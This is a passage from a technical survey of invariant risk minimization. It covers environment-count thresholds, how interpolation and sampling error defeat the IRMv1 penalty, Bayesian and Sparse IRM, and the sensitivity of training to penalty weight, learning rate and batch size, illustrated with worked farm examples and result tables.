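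The theorem is also much weaker when k is small. At k = 1 and ε = 2, the bound p is 0.88, so the constructed predictor can differ from the invariant one on most of the training data. IRM's success on Coloured MNIST therefore does not conflict with the theorem.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also argue that ERM would do as well as IRM if the training environments covered the space of possible environments. This is plausible if the training set includes environments where the correlations are reversed, but including every value of the spurious features is not enough. In Coloured MNIST, both colours occur with both labels during training, yet ERM fails when the correlation reverses at test time, while IRM mostly does not.

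### When IRM is provably optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result that requires neither linearity nor Gaussian data. They split the covariates into X₁ and X₂ and consider every possible environment in which the distribution of the outcome given X₁ stays the same. Φ and the final predictor can be any continuous functions. For squared error, the solution of the full IRM problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

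- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁.
- Φ outputs at least as many numbers as X₁ contains.
- The distribution of the outcome given X₁ has a continuous density.

For classification with cross-entropy, the last condition gives way to a requirement that at least two labels are possible at every value of X₁.

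None of the conditions limits the size of X₂, so the result allows any number of spurious covariates. But the first condition excludes by assumption the difficulty that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified. In their linear model, this condition fails when m is at most k, because the feature p · z_s is invariant across the training environments but not in others. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that no one has found conditions on the training environments that guarantee the first condition in their more general setting.

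The two non-linear results are compatible. The predictor built from balls is only approximately invariant, because its best final classifier differs slightly between environments. The exact constraint that Toyota and Fukumizu study would therefore rule it out, but IRMv1 replaces that constraint with a penalty, which is close to zero for this predictor. Their theorem also assumes that the full IRM problem can be solved, and they do not analyse whether IRMv1 solves it.

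### Matching covariances in stages

In the same talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more environments than spurious dimensions "seems unachievable in practice". They suggested that, under the right assumptions, about √k or even log k environments might be enough.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, proved the logarithmic version for a different method. They keep the Gaussian model but let the way spurious features vary together differ between environments. Each environment's covariance matrix for these features must have a random part but can otherwise be arbitrary.

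The method looks for features whose covariance, given the label, is the same in every environment. Matching the covariance of r features gives about r² equations per environment, and a linear map from d covariates to r features has r × d entries. Matching all the environments at once would therefore require more than about d/r environments for the equations to outnumber the entries.

Iterative feature matching divides the environments into small groups and uses one group per round. Each round keeps the largest set of remaining features whose covariances match across all environments in that group. A combination of spurious features may match by chance in one group, but it is unlikely to match again in a fresh one. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so 32 dimensions take about five rounds and 1,000 take about ten. Each round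 needs a constant number of environments, up to logarithmic factors.

Chen and colleagues prove that even with random covariances, a purely spurious feature still satisfies IRM's constraint when m ≤ k and the means are linearly independent. Each environment again restricts the weights to an ellipsoid that contains the zero predictor. When m = k, the ellipsoids generally meet in an even number of points, so they must share at least one point besides zero. IRM can select such a feature if it separates the classes better than the invariant features do. ERM also fails in this range, because any linear classifier that exceeds a certain accuracy in every training environment is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means reverse.

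In simulations with three invariant and 32 spurious features, Chen and colleagues trained on between 3 and 15 environments with 1,000 samples each. Their method had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. CORAL, an existing method that matches feature means and covariances while training the classifier, also needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM.

The theory covers only linear mixtures of features, and the algorithm needs the number of invariant features as an input. A second experiment used digit images with an added row of spurious noise. The authors expected the matching stage of their method to fail with neural networks because it ignores the labels' usefulness when choosing features, so they instead tested versions of CORAL that match features at several layers. These did better than matching at the last layer alone.

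### Recovering the invariant subspace

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) avoids IRM's difficult optimisation. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, averages the covariates of the positive class in each environment. It then discards the directions in which these averages vary and trains an ordinary classifier on the remaining directions.

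In the example with two environments, the positive-class averages are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with the invariant feature first. They differ only in the direction (0, 1, −1), so ISR-Mean discards z₁ − z₂ but keeps z₁ + z₂, the same misleading combination that IRM accepts. Like IRM, it needs k + 1 environments. Its advantage is that standard methods can reliably solve each step.

Their second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances and needs only two environments. Suppose that, given the label, the variances of the three features are (1, 1, 1) in the first environment and (1, 4, 4) in the second. Subtracting them gives (0, 3, 3), which identifies the first feature as the invariant one. With a thousand spurious features, the difference would have a thousand non-zero entries, and two environments would still be enough.

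IRM still fails on the same data. The combination (z₁ + 4z₂)/√17 has mean 1/√17 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 4/√17 and variance 4 in the second. The ratio of mean to variance is the same in both, so IRM accepts the combination. The two environments contain enough information to find the invariant feature, but IRM's test does not use that information.

ISR-Cov works only if the variance of every spurious feature changes across environments. If only the variance of z₁ changed, ISR-Cov would keep z₂. When the variances are close, noise in a finite sample can also hide the difference.

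Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on the classification problems of Aubin and colleagues, with five invariant features, five spurious features and between 2 and 10 environments. In the problem closest to the theory, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once there were more than five environments, while IRM needed more environments than ISR-Mean. ISR-Cov needed two, but only after they changed the problem so that the spurious variances differed.

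The algorithms can also use features from trained neural networks. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species, ISR-Cov raised an ERM-trained network's accuracy on its worst group from 62.9% to 82.5%. A network trained to minimise loss on the worst group reached 90.8% without ISR-Cov.

Having more than two classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends the method so that each class contributes its own differences between environments. The method then needs about k/c + 1 environments, where c is the number of classes. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. For regression, it still needs k + 1.

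All of these methods assume more than IRM does. They need the distribution of the invariant features given the label to stay the same across environments, whereas IRM needs only the average outcome given those features to do so. The farm example violates the stronger assumption because the variance of rainfall given the harvest is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other. A method that matches covariances would therefore discard rainfall, the one covariate that IRM correctly keeps.

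### How different the environments are

More recent theory focuses less on the number of environments than on how they differ. Zhou and colleagues study a regression model in which each spurious feature is a multiple of the outcome plus noise, and the multiples change between environments. The invariant part is generally identifiable if the differences between environments span all k spurious dimensions. A set of m environments has at most m − 1 independent differences, so this condition again requires at least k + 1 environments. They point out that fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a more limited way.

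If the multiples do not change at all, no amount of data can identify the invariant part. If they change only a little, identifying it takes more samples. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the separation between environments, so halving the separation quadruples the number. The environments must still vary in every spurious direction.

In a simulation with 20 covariates, four of them invariant, Zhou and colleagues raised the separation γ from 0.1 to 0.6, and the accuracy of selecting the invariant covariates rose from 20% to 100%. They used four environments by default, far fewer than the 17 that the spanning condition would require for 16 spurious dimensions. The task was easier than the general problem because each covariate was either invariant or spurious, not a mixture of the two.

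*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) studies how many training environments are enough when they are drawn at random from the same family as future ones. The goal is a predictor with reasonably low error on every member of the family. The number needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, a new measure closely tied to the VC dimension, which is a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. This result does not contradict the k + 1 threshold, because it assumes random sampling and accepts a predictor that is good enough, while IRM aims for the best worst-case performance under arbitrary changes to the spurious features.

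*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) gives a two-part error bound for ERM. The first part shrinks as environments and samples are added. The second measures how far the test environments are from the training ones, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

It is hard to know in practice whether the environments are varied enough. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the requirement for sufficient and diverse training environments impractical and the guarantees that depend on it weak. Adding environments can also have a drawback. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that each new environment shrinks the set of features that are invariant across all of them. A feature that is reliable in nine hospitals out of ten would be excluded, although it might be very useful in an eleventh.

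## What happens when covariates outnumber samples

The thresholds for the number of environments assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, a model with enough covariates can fit every training example exactly, including the random noise in the outcomes. The IRMv1 penalty for such a model is zero, even if the model relies heavily on spurious covariates.

### A perfect fit has zero penalty

With squared error, the IRMv1 penalty for each environment is four times the square of the average of (prediction − outcome) × prediction. A model that interpolates the training data predicts every outcome exactly, so this average, and so the penalty, is zero in every environment.

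Two data points are enough to show this in the farm example. Suppose each environment has one year of data, with every quantity measured as a difference from its long-run average. In the first environment, rainfall is 3, the harvest is 5 and the grain in the barn is 6. In the second, rainfall is 4, the harvest is 2 and the grain in the barn is 1.

| Rule | Coefficients on rainfall and barn | Total squared error | Total penalty |
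|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 and 0 | 8 | 400 |
| Interpolating | 1/3 and 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The interpolating rule has a lower training error and a lower penalty than the causal rule, so IRMv1 selects it at every λ, as ERM does. Raising λ only worsens the causal rule's score.

Lin, Dong and colleagues proved in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that the same thing happens with the full IRM constraint. If the loss cannot be negative and a model has zero training loss in every environment, changing its final predictor cannot lower the loss in any of them. Every interpolating model therefore solves the IRM problem, however badly it predicts outside the training data. They extend the result to risk extrapolation, which penalises the variance of the training losses across environments, because that variance is zero when every loss is zero.

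A linear model has one coefficient per covariate and must satisfy one equation per example to fit the data exactly. It can therefore usually do so once d, the number of covariates, is at least nm, the total number of samples. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) considers invariant, spurious and pure noise covariates, all of which count towards d. If the spurious and noise covariates alone outnumber the samples, a model that uses no invariant covariates can also reach zero loss, however much the environments differ.

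Whether a linear model can fit arbitrary labels depends on the number of linearly independent covariates, which can be well below d. A red or green digit has 2,352 covariates, but its blue channel is always empty, so at most 1,568 of them are linearly independent. A linear model on these pixels could not fit arbitrary labels for two environments of 1,000 images each, even though d exceeds the total of 2,000 images. Neural networks are far more flexible. The network in the original Coloured MNIST experiment has 392 inputs and 390 hidden units, so its first layer alone has more than 150,000 weights for 50,000 training images.

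### The same problem in classification

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a classifier counts as interpolating the training data when it puts every example on the correct side of the boundary. Multiplying all of its scores by a large enough number then brings both the loss and the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

Let s be an example's score multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so s is positive when the prediction is correct. The example's loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its derivative with respect to IRMv1's dummy multiplier is −s/(1 + eˢ). The table covers the case where every example in an environment has the same s.

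| s | Loss | Penalty at λ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 7,233 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 112 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 0.000002 |

Even a very large λ has almost no effect once the scores are large enough.

Many classifiers may separate the same training data, so it matters which of them IRMv1 finds. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies this for linear models with a small amount of weight decay, which penalises large coefficients. As the weight decay tends to zero, IRMv1 and ERM with logistic loss both tend to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. When the scores are large, the examples closest to the boundary contribute most of IRMv1's penalty, so training reduces the penalty by widening the margin instead of making the classifier invariant.

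Separating two classes is also easier than fitting numerical outcomes exactly, so classifiers can interpolate even when d is well below the number of samples. In an experiment by Wald and colleagues on the Waterbirds dataset, logistic regression separated 4,795 training images with only about 1,000 features.

### Sampling error causes trouble earlier

Finite samples cause a milder problem for IRM even when interpolation is impossible. An invariant predictor has zero penalty when the penalty is computed from exact averages, but sampling error makes the penalty positive.

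In the farm example, the IRMv1 gradient for the rule "harvest equals rainfall" is −2 times the average product of the rainfall and the noise in the harvest. Its expected value is zero, but over n samples it has variance 4s²/n. With 1,000 samples per environment, the expected penalty is therefore 0.4 when s = 10 and 1.6 when s = 20. At λ = 100,000, the two penalties together add 200,000 to the objective on average, compared with a training error of 30. Multiplying the gradients of two independent minibatches does not remove this error, because both come from the same fixed sample.

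Always predicting zero has no penalty and a training error of 60, so on average the correct rule beats the zero predictor only if 2,000λ/n is less than 30. At λ = 100,000, this requires about 6.7 million samples per environment. A smaller λ would require less data but leave more weight on the barn. With k copies of the harvest record, the λ needed to keep that weight small grows with k², so the number of samples needed grows too.

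Enforcing the constraint exactly does not help. With exact averages, the two ellipses of zero-penalty predictors touch at the rainfall rule. Sampling errors move the ellipses slightly, so they either cross at two points near the rule or miss each other there. For large n, the weight b on the barn at the crossing points satisfies approximately

b² = 20(z₂ − z₁)/√n

where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal errors, one from each environment. Half of the time the right side is negative. The ellipses then miss each other, and the only predictors with zero penalty in both environments are at or near zero. In the other half of cases, with a million samples per environment, b typically has a size of about 0.14. It shrinks with the fourth root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data.

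Kamath and colleagues found similar behaviour in their two-covariate version of Coloured MNIST. They used three environments. Shape doesn't match the label 25% of the time in all three, while colour doesn't match it 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the environment. Linear IRM finds the correct predictor from these exact rates. They then changed each rate by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. An error of that size is typical when estimating a rate of 0.25 from 7,500 examples.

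After this change, only the zero predictor satisfied linear IRM's constraint. IRMv1 behaved almost as before at small λ, then jumped to the zero predictor as λ increased. Minimising the objective with the paper's numbers puts the jump at roughly λ = 10,000. The paper suggests increasing λ at a suitable rate as the sample grows. For full IRM, it proposes accepting a final predictor whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best in each environment, but calls implementing this an open challenge.

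### How many samples IRM needs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives a guarantee for a version of linear IRM with such a tolerance, in which the average penalty may be as large as about ε instead of zero. The method chooses from a finite set H of predictors that includes the correct one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the correct ones is at most ε if the total number of samples is greater than

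(16L⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ)

where L is a bound on the derivative in the penalty and |H| is the number of predictors in H.

The guarantee depends on the number of covariates, d, through |H|, the number of possible predictors. If a computer stores each coefficient in 32 bits, |H| is 2³²ᵈ, and its logarithm grows in proportion to d. If L is fixed, doubling the number of covariates requires about twice as many samples. Halving the distance to the correct coefficients requires 16 times as many, the same fourth-root rate as in the farm example. The guarantee also assumes a version of the 2019 general-position condition that requires at least 2d environments, or 20 for ten covariates.

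ERM has no such guarantee when some covariates are effects of the outcome or share a hidden cause with it, because it can remain biased even with unlimited data. But under covariate shift, where only the distribution of the covariates changes and the average outcome given all of them stays fixed, ERM and IRM both learn the correct predictor. For a large H, the bounds on the number of samples they need are almost the same, because the logarithm contains 2|H| for ERM and 4|H| for IRM.

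The paper tests this with regressions on ten covariates and two training environments. The table gives the squared distance between the estimated and correct coefficients, averaged over 25 trials.

| Problem | ERM, 50 samples | IRM, 50 | ERM, 500 | IRM, 500 | ERM, 2,000 | IRM, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Hidden common cause | 1.48 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
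| Some covariates are effects | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Hidden cause and effects | 1.81 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

With 2,000 samples, ERM is more accurate than IRM under covariate shift. The two are equally accurate with a hidden common cause, where ERM's bias happens to be very small. IRM's large advantage in the hidden-cause problem at 50 samples therefore comes mostly from lower random error. The IRM penalty may not be the reason for this advantage, because the experiment solved ERM's least-squares problem exactly but trained IRM by gradient descent, which can act as mild regularisation.

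IRM is clearly better when some covariates are effects, but its error hardly falls after 1,000 samples. A likely cause is the penalty weight λ. The largest value available was 0.1, a million times smaller than in the sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues, and λ was chosen by performance in the training environments, where using the effects helps. Too few environments cannot explain the result, because the problem has the same structure as the farm example with several harvest records, where two environments are enough.

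The results on coloured digits follow the same pattern. In a version with covariate shift, the test error at 60,000 images was 8.2% for ERM and 9.6% for IRM. In a version where a hidden variable links colour and label, the two methods were about equal up to 5,000 images, but at 60,000 the errors were 67.6% for ERM and 44.9% for IRM.

### When no interpolating classifier is invariant

If many models fit the training data perfectly, one of them might still be invariant, and a better training method might find it. Wald and colleagues proved that this is sometimes impossible. Their model has only one spurious dimension:

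x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The invariant signal points in a random direction μ_c, and the spurious signal points in a random perpendicular direction μ_s. Each of the d covariates also has independent Gaussian noise. Only the number θ, which lies between −1 and 1, changes between environments. With unlimited data, two training environments would be enough to rule out the spurious signal.

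The theorem covers two environments with more than 65 samples each. The first has θ = 1, and θ in the second must be above a limit that depends on the sample sizes and on the margin by which the classifier separates the data. For any such case there are signal strengths, a noise level and a d larger than the total sample size for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

- A simple classifier, the average of y·x over the training examples, separates the training data.
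- Any classifier that a learning method finds and that separates the data by the chosen margin is wrong at least half of the time for some θ.
- A method that does not interpolate finds a classifier whose error is as small as desired for every θ.

The proof shows that only directions present in the training data are useful to a learned classifier, since any other direction is almost perpendicular to both signals when d is large. The classifier's coefficients are therefore effectively a weighted sum of the training examples, Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ. Because the theorem assumes weak signals and a very large d, different examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the score of example i depends mainly on its own weight βᵢ. Separating the data by a margin therefore requires every βᵢ to be positive.

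Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Only the first environment's examples then contain the spurious signal, and because their weights are all positive, their contributions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose also that the first environment has 800 examples and the second has 100, all with equal weights, and that the spurious signal is twice as strong as the invariant one. The classifier then responds about 3.6 times as strongly to the spurious signal as to the invariant one. If θ becomes −1, the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

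The classifier that points along μ_c is invariant and separates the training data. But no method can reliably identify it from the data, because other classifiers separate the same examples at least as well. This argument assumes that μ_c is random, so it does not rule out success for someone who already knows roughly which direction μ_c points.

The theorem also restricts θ. With equal sample sizes and the largest margin the theorem allows, θ in the second environment must be above about −0.01, so the theorem does not cover balanced data in which the spurious correlation clearly reverses between the two training environments. This restriction disappears only if the first environment is thousands of times larger than the second. The theorem shows that some high-dimensional problems defeat every interpolating method, but not that all do.

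### Fitting first and enforcing invariance later

The method that succeeds in the theorem has two stages. It splits each environment's data in half and uses the first halves to compute one classifier per environment, w₁ and w₂, by averaging y·x. It then uses the second halves to choose the coefficients v₁ and v₂ in the combined classifier v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. The coefficients must give positive examples the same average score in both environments and, subject to that, fit the labels as well as possible.

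If θ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, w₁ contains μ_c + μ_s and w₂ contains μ_c + 0.5μ_s, plus noise. Subtracting half of w₁ from w₂ removes the spurious signal and leaves 0.5μ_c. But the subtraction gives the first environment's examples negative weights, so the combined classifier tends to misclassify the examples used to compute w₁. An interpolating method cannot reproduce this solution because it must fit every training example.

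The invariance condition applies to only two numbers, whatever d is, so the second stage cannot interpolate. The first stage still depends on d, because w₁ and w₂ contain noise from every covariate. According to the bound in the proof, if the signals and the noise per covariate stay fixed, the number of samples in the smaller environment has to grow in proportion to d. The method also works only if θ differs between the environments.

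Wald and colleagues simulated this model with 800 and 100 training examples, θ = 1 and θ = 0, and d from about ten to more than a thousand. At low d, IRMv1 and several other invariance methods had much better worst-case accuracy than ERM. As d increased past about 100, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage shrank until IRMv1 was almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method did not interpolate and stayed accurate.

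Their Waterbirds experiment used a fairness penalty instead of IRM, to equalise the share of waterbirds that the classifier missed on water and land backgrounds. In ordinary training, the penalty worked with fewer than 1,000 features but stopped working once the classifier interpolated. In a two-stage version, it reduced the difference between the two miss rates by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. This supports the general argument about penalties and interpolation, but does not test IRMv1 on photographs.

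### Watching the penalty disappear

Lin and colleagues observed the same process in neural networks trained on Coloured MNIST with ERM. They measured the risk-extrapolation penalty but did not use it in training. The penalty rose as the network learned to use colour, then fell to zero as the network memorised the training images. At the end of training, changing the colour could still change the prediction for 60% to 70% of test images. The penalty reached zero sooner in wider networks and with fewer training images.

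Training with IRMv1, risk extrapolation and a third invariance method again reduced the penalties to zero, but 20% to 40% of test predictions still depended on colour.

Weight decay and early stopping, two ordinary measures against overfitting, did not solve the problem. With 10,000 images and no weight decay, IRMv1 reached 95.2% training accuracy but only 21.8% test accuracy. Training accuracy that high is possible only by memorising many of the randomly flipped labels. Increasing the weight decay raised test accuracy to at most about 50%, and at the strongest setting training accuracy fell to 50% as well. The best result with early stopping was 50.7%. Since guessing gives 50%, these measures stopped the network from relying on colour but did not make it recognise shape.

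Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, gives a theoretical argument for strong regularisation when data are scarce. The proposed error bound applies to ERM with a complexity penalty, not to IRM. Stronger regularisation reduces one part of the bound but cannot reduce another, which measures the distance between the training and test environments.

The first part also has a faulty proof, which rescales the error but not the corresponding stability constant. The result fails for two environments with one example each, where each loss is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average loss exceeds its expected value by 0.5 with probability 1/4, but Zheng's formula gives an upper bound of 0.018 for this probability. The paper therefore does not establish the guarantee in its title.

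### Bayesian IRM

IRMv1 tests whether one particular final predictor is optimal. Lin and colleagues replace that predictor with a probability distribution over many possible ones, which stays spread out when the data leave the coefficients uncertain. Their method, Bayesian IRM, works as follows:

1. For the current representation Φ, estimate a shared distribution of final predictors from the pooled data.
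2. Estimate a separate distribution for each environment from that environment's data alone.
3. Penalise Φ by the amount that each environment's own distribution predicts its data better than the shared distribution does.

The separate distributions should nearly match the shared one if Φ keeps only invariant features, but differ from it if Φ keeps colour, because colour's reliability varies between environments. A spread-out distribution also includes predictors that do not fit the training data perfectly, which may explain why the penalty does not vanish as soon as the best single predictor fits them perfectly.

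Estimating a distribution for each environment from scratch at every training step would be slow, so the method starts from the shared distribution and moves its centre by one gradient step on the environment's data. It also uses the same random draws for both distributions, so most of the sampling noise cancels in the comparison. Only the final predictor has a distribution, which limits the extra training time. Training took 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 for a small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, a larger image network.

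The table shows test accuracy on Coloured MNIST, again with a network trained without the spurious colour as the reference.

| Training images | Reference (%) | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | Bayesian IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 72.5 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| 20,000 | 69.5 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| 10,000 | 67.0 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 66.4 |
| 5,000 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 60.0 |

With the full data set, the Bayesian version improves on IRMv1 by only 2.5 points, but with 10,000 images it improves by about 31 points and almost matches the reference. Its accuracy also depends less on network size. When the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units with 10,000 images, its accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.5%, while that of risk extrapolation fell from 55.2% to 32.4%.

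The gains were smaller on harder images. In a test that joined each photograph to a handwritten digit as the spurious feature, Bayesian IRM reached 59.3%, compared with 51.3% for IRMv1 and 83.7% for the reference network. Bayesian IRM therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between IRMv1 and the reference network.

A simpler experiment shows that Bayesian IRM also helps when the model cannot interpolate the training data. It used a linear model whose covariates were two causes and two effects of the outcome. As the training data fell from 5,000 samples to 500, IRMv1's squared error in the test environment rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while Bayesian IRM's rose from 1.82 to 3.86. A linear model with four covariates cannot interpolate 500 noisy samples, so the increase in IRMv1's test error must come from sampling error.

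The theory supporting the method is limited. Lin and colleagues proved that the Bayesian penalty tends to zero for an invariant representation as the sample grows, so with enough data the method barely penalises the right answer. Their evidence that it rejects spurious features in small samples is experimental. Unlike Sparse IRM, though, the method does not assume that only a few features matter.

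### Sparse IRM

Zhou and colleagues prevent interpolation by restricting training to part of the model. In their linear version, Φ selects at most K covariates. If K is well below the number of samples, the model usually cannot fit the noise in the outcomes, so the penalty still has an effect.

For a neural network, each weight in Φ has a switch that is either on or off. Training adjusts the probability that each switch is on and, from the start, keeps the sum of these probabilities at or below K. An earlier approach trains the full network first and then removes small weights. But if the full network has already fitted the data with spurious and noise features, the invariant features may have no weight, and this step would delete them permanently.

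Their theorem for the linear model requires a sample size per environment of the form

n > Q₁ + Q₂ ln(d/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. If Q₁ and Q₂ stay fixed, going from 1,000 covariates to a million adds only about 6.9Q₂ samples. Without the cap, a linear model with a million covariates could interpolate up to about a million samples.

On Coloured MNIST with 50,000 images, the test accuracy of ordinary IRMv1 fell once the hidden layers had more than 160 units, while its training accuracy kept rising. Test accuracy rose steadily with width for both ERM and a reference network trained without the spurious colour. Zhou and colleagues report that Sparse IRM improved on earlier methods by "up to 29% in accuracy", which could mean percentage points or a relative gain.

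The method requires the invariant features to be few enough to fit under the cap. Zhou and colleagues also assume that spurious and noise features greatly outnumber them, so that a small model cannot represent them all and has to use the invariant ones to reduce its loss. Coloured MNIST does not fit this assumption well. Colour is a single spurious dimension and is easier to compute than the shape of a digit, so even a small network can easily represent it. The cap can stop the network from memorising images, but the IRM penalty is still needed to stop it from using colour.

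In other problems, the cap could exclude a spurious solution directly. In the earlier calculation with one cause and several effects, the wrong predictor beats the causal one only if it uses the cause and at least five effects, so a cap of five covariates would make IRM select the causal predictor, however many effects were available. If the outcome had ten causes, the same cap would exclude the correct predictor too.

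## Optimisation and the cost of tuning

Even when the correct predictor has the lowest IRMv1 objective, training may not find it. The result depends on the penalty weight λ, the step at which λ rises to its full value, the learning rate, the batch size and the stopping point. ERM also needs the last three, but in IRM good values for them depend on the penalty.

### A trap with one covariate

The IRMv1 objective is not convex. It can have several separate low points, and gradient descent settles in whichever one it reaches. One covariate is enough to cause this. Suppose that rainfall is the only covariate in the farm example, so the predictor is aX₁. Over the two training environments, s = 10 and s = 20, the totals are

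squared error: 30(1 − a)² + 30
penalty: 2,000a²(1 − a)²

The error has a single low point at a = 1. The penalty has low points at a = 0 and a = 1, with a hill between them at a = 1/2. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives either a = 1 or

a(1 − 2a) = 0.015/λ.

The left side is at most 1/8, so this equation has no solution when λ is below 0.12. For larger λ it has two solutions, a local minimum close to zero and a local maximum.

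| λ | Low points | Starting values that lead to the useless one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | a = 1 | none |
| 1 | a = 0.015 and a = 1 | below 0.48 |
| 100,000 | a ≈ 0 and a = 1 | below 0.50 |

With more covariates, the low points become separate pieces of the zero-penalty surface, and one piece contains the zero predictor. The sample code from Arjovsky and colleagues starts every coefficient at 1, which is already the right answer in the one-covariate problem.

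### Raising the penalty during training

A neural network often starts with outputs close to zero. If λ is large from the beginning, the penalty pushes them towards zero instead of towards the invariant solution. The usual remedy is to train with a small λ first and raise it later. In the one-covariate problem, training with λ = 0 takes a to 1, and raising λ afterwards does no harm.

With the barn included, this warm-up leads to the ERM predictor, which relies almost entirely on the barn. After λ is raised to 100,000, training must shift the weight from the barn to rainfall. With small enough steps, gradient descent follows a path of low penalty, passes near weights of 0.71 on rainfall and 0.50 on the barn, and ends close to the rainfall rule. The total training error rises from about 2 to about 27 along the way, so anyone watching only that error would think training had gone wrong.

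In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues found that both IRM and their own method were very sensitive to when the penalty weight was increased. On Coloured MNIST, increasing it suddenly after about 100 passes through the data worked best. Increasing it gradually on an exponential schedule did much worse, though still better than chance.

Training appears to have two stages, in which the network first learns features that predict the label and the penalty then selects the stable ones. If the penalty rises too early, it pushes the network towards a constant prediction before the network has learned any useful features. If it rises after the network has begun to memorise the training images, the penalty is already close to zero and has little effect. The warm-up before the penalty rises is useful even while colour dominates the predictions. Accuracy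 soon reached about 85% on the training images and 15% on the test images, close to the 85% and 10% that colour alone would give. Accuracy on greyscale images kept improving, however, so the network was still learning about shape.

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule for choosing when to raise the penalty without looking at the test environment. They suggest raising it when accuracy on the training images starts to exceed accuracy on fresh images with the same colour correlation, which is a sign of memorisation. They derived the rule from their Coloured MNIST runs and say it still needs testing on another task.

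Rosenfeld and colleagues compare this finding with their own simulation, which also needed careful tuning even though it had only nine features and followed their theoretical model exactly. They settled on one combination of λ and learning rate that worked reasonably well in all five runs.

### The learning rate depends on the penalty weight

Near a = 1 in the one-covariate problem, the second derivative of the objective is 60 + 4,000λ. Gradient descent is stable there only if the learning rate is below 2/(60 + 4,000λ). This limit is 0.033 for ERM (λ = 0), 0.0005 at λ = 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁹ at λ = 100,000. A learning rate that works during the warm-up can therefore make training diverge as soon as λ rises.

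One way to keep the updates stable when λ rises is to lower the learning rate in proportion, as Krueger and colleagues did on Coloured MNIST. Another is to leave the penalty unchanged and divide the training error by a large number, as they did in an experiment on company finances. Both methods make the training error's influence on each update very small. Where the penalty is flat, only the training error can move the predictor towards the right answer, so progress there becomes slow.

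The weights that suit different problems are far apart:

| Problem | Penalty weights tried | Weight used for IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 100 to 1,000,000 | about 91,257 |
| Predicting whether companies gain value | – | 10,000 |
| Simulated robot control | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 | 1 |
| Photographs and drawings | 0.0001 to 10, in powers of ten | 0.1 |

The range for Coloured MNIST and the other three rows come from Krueger and colleagues, while 91,257 is the weight from the original IRM experiment. In the robot experiments, Krueger and colleagues also tried raising the penalty after 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 iterations and chose 10,000. In the finance experiment, they raised it after 1,000. The weights are not on a common scale because the losses and models differ, but a user who kept the λ for handwritten digits when moving to photographs would be wrong by a factor of almost a million.

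### Smaller batches

The original Coloured MNIST experiment used all 50,000 training images in every step, and most later work did the same. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compares this with batches of 1,000. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over several test environments. IRMv0 is a variant of IRMv1 that also trains the final predictor w and penalises the gradient with respect to all of w.

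| Method | All 50,000 images | All images, sharpness-aware | Batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.13 | 67.79 | 68.33 |
| IRMv0 | 65.39 | 66.99 | 68.37 |
| Risk extrapolation | 67.42 | 67.82 | 68.42 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.93 | 68.32 | 68.71 |
| Sparse IRM | 67.72 | 68.13 | 68.81 |
| Average of seven methods | 67.02 | 67.63 | 68.44 |

The paper argues that small batches work better because the randomness they add helps training escape poor local minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training away from narrow minima, was the best of three techniques for improving large-batch training, but small batches did better for every method.

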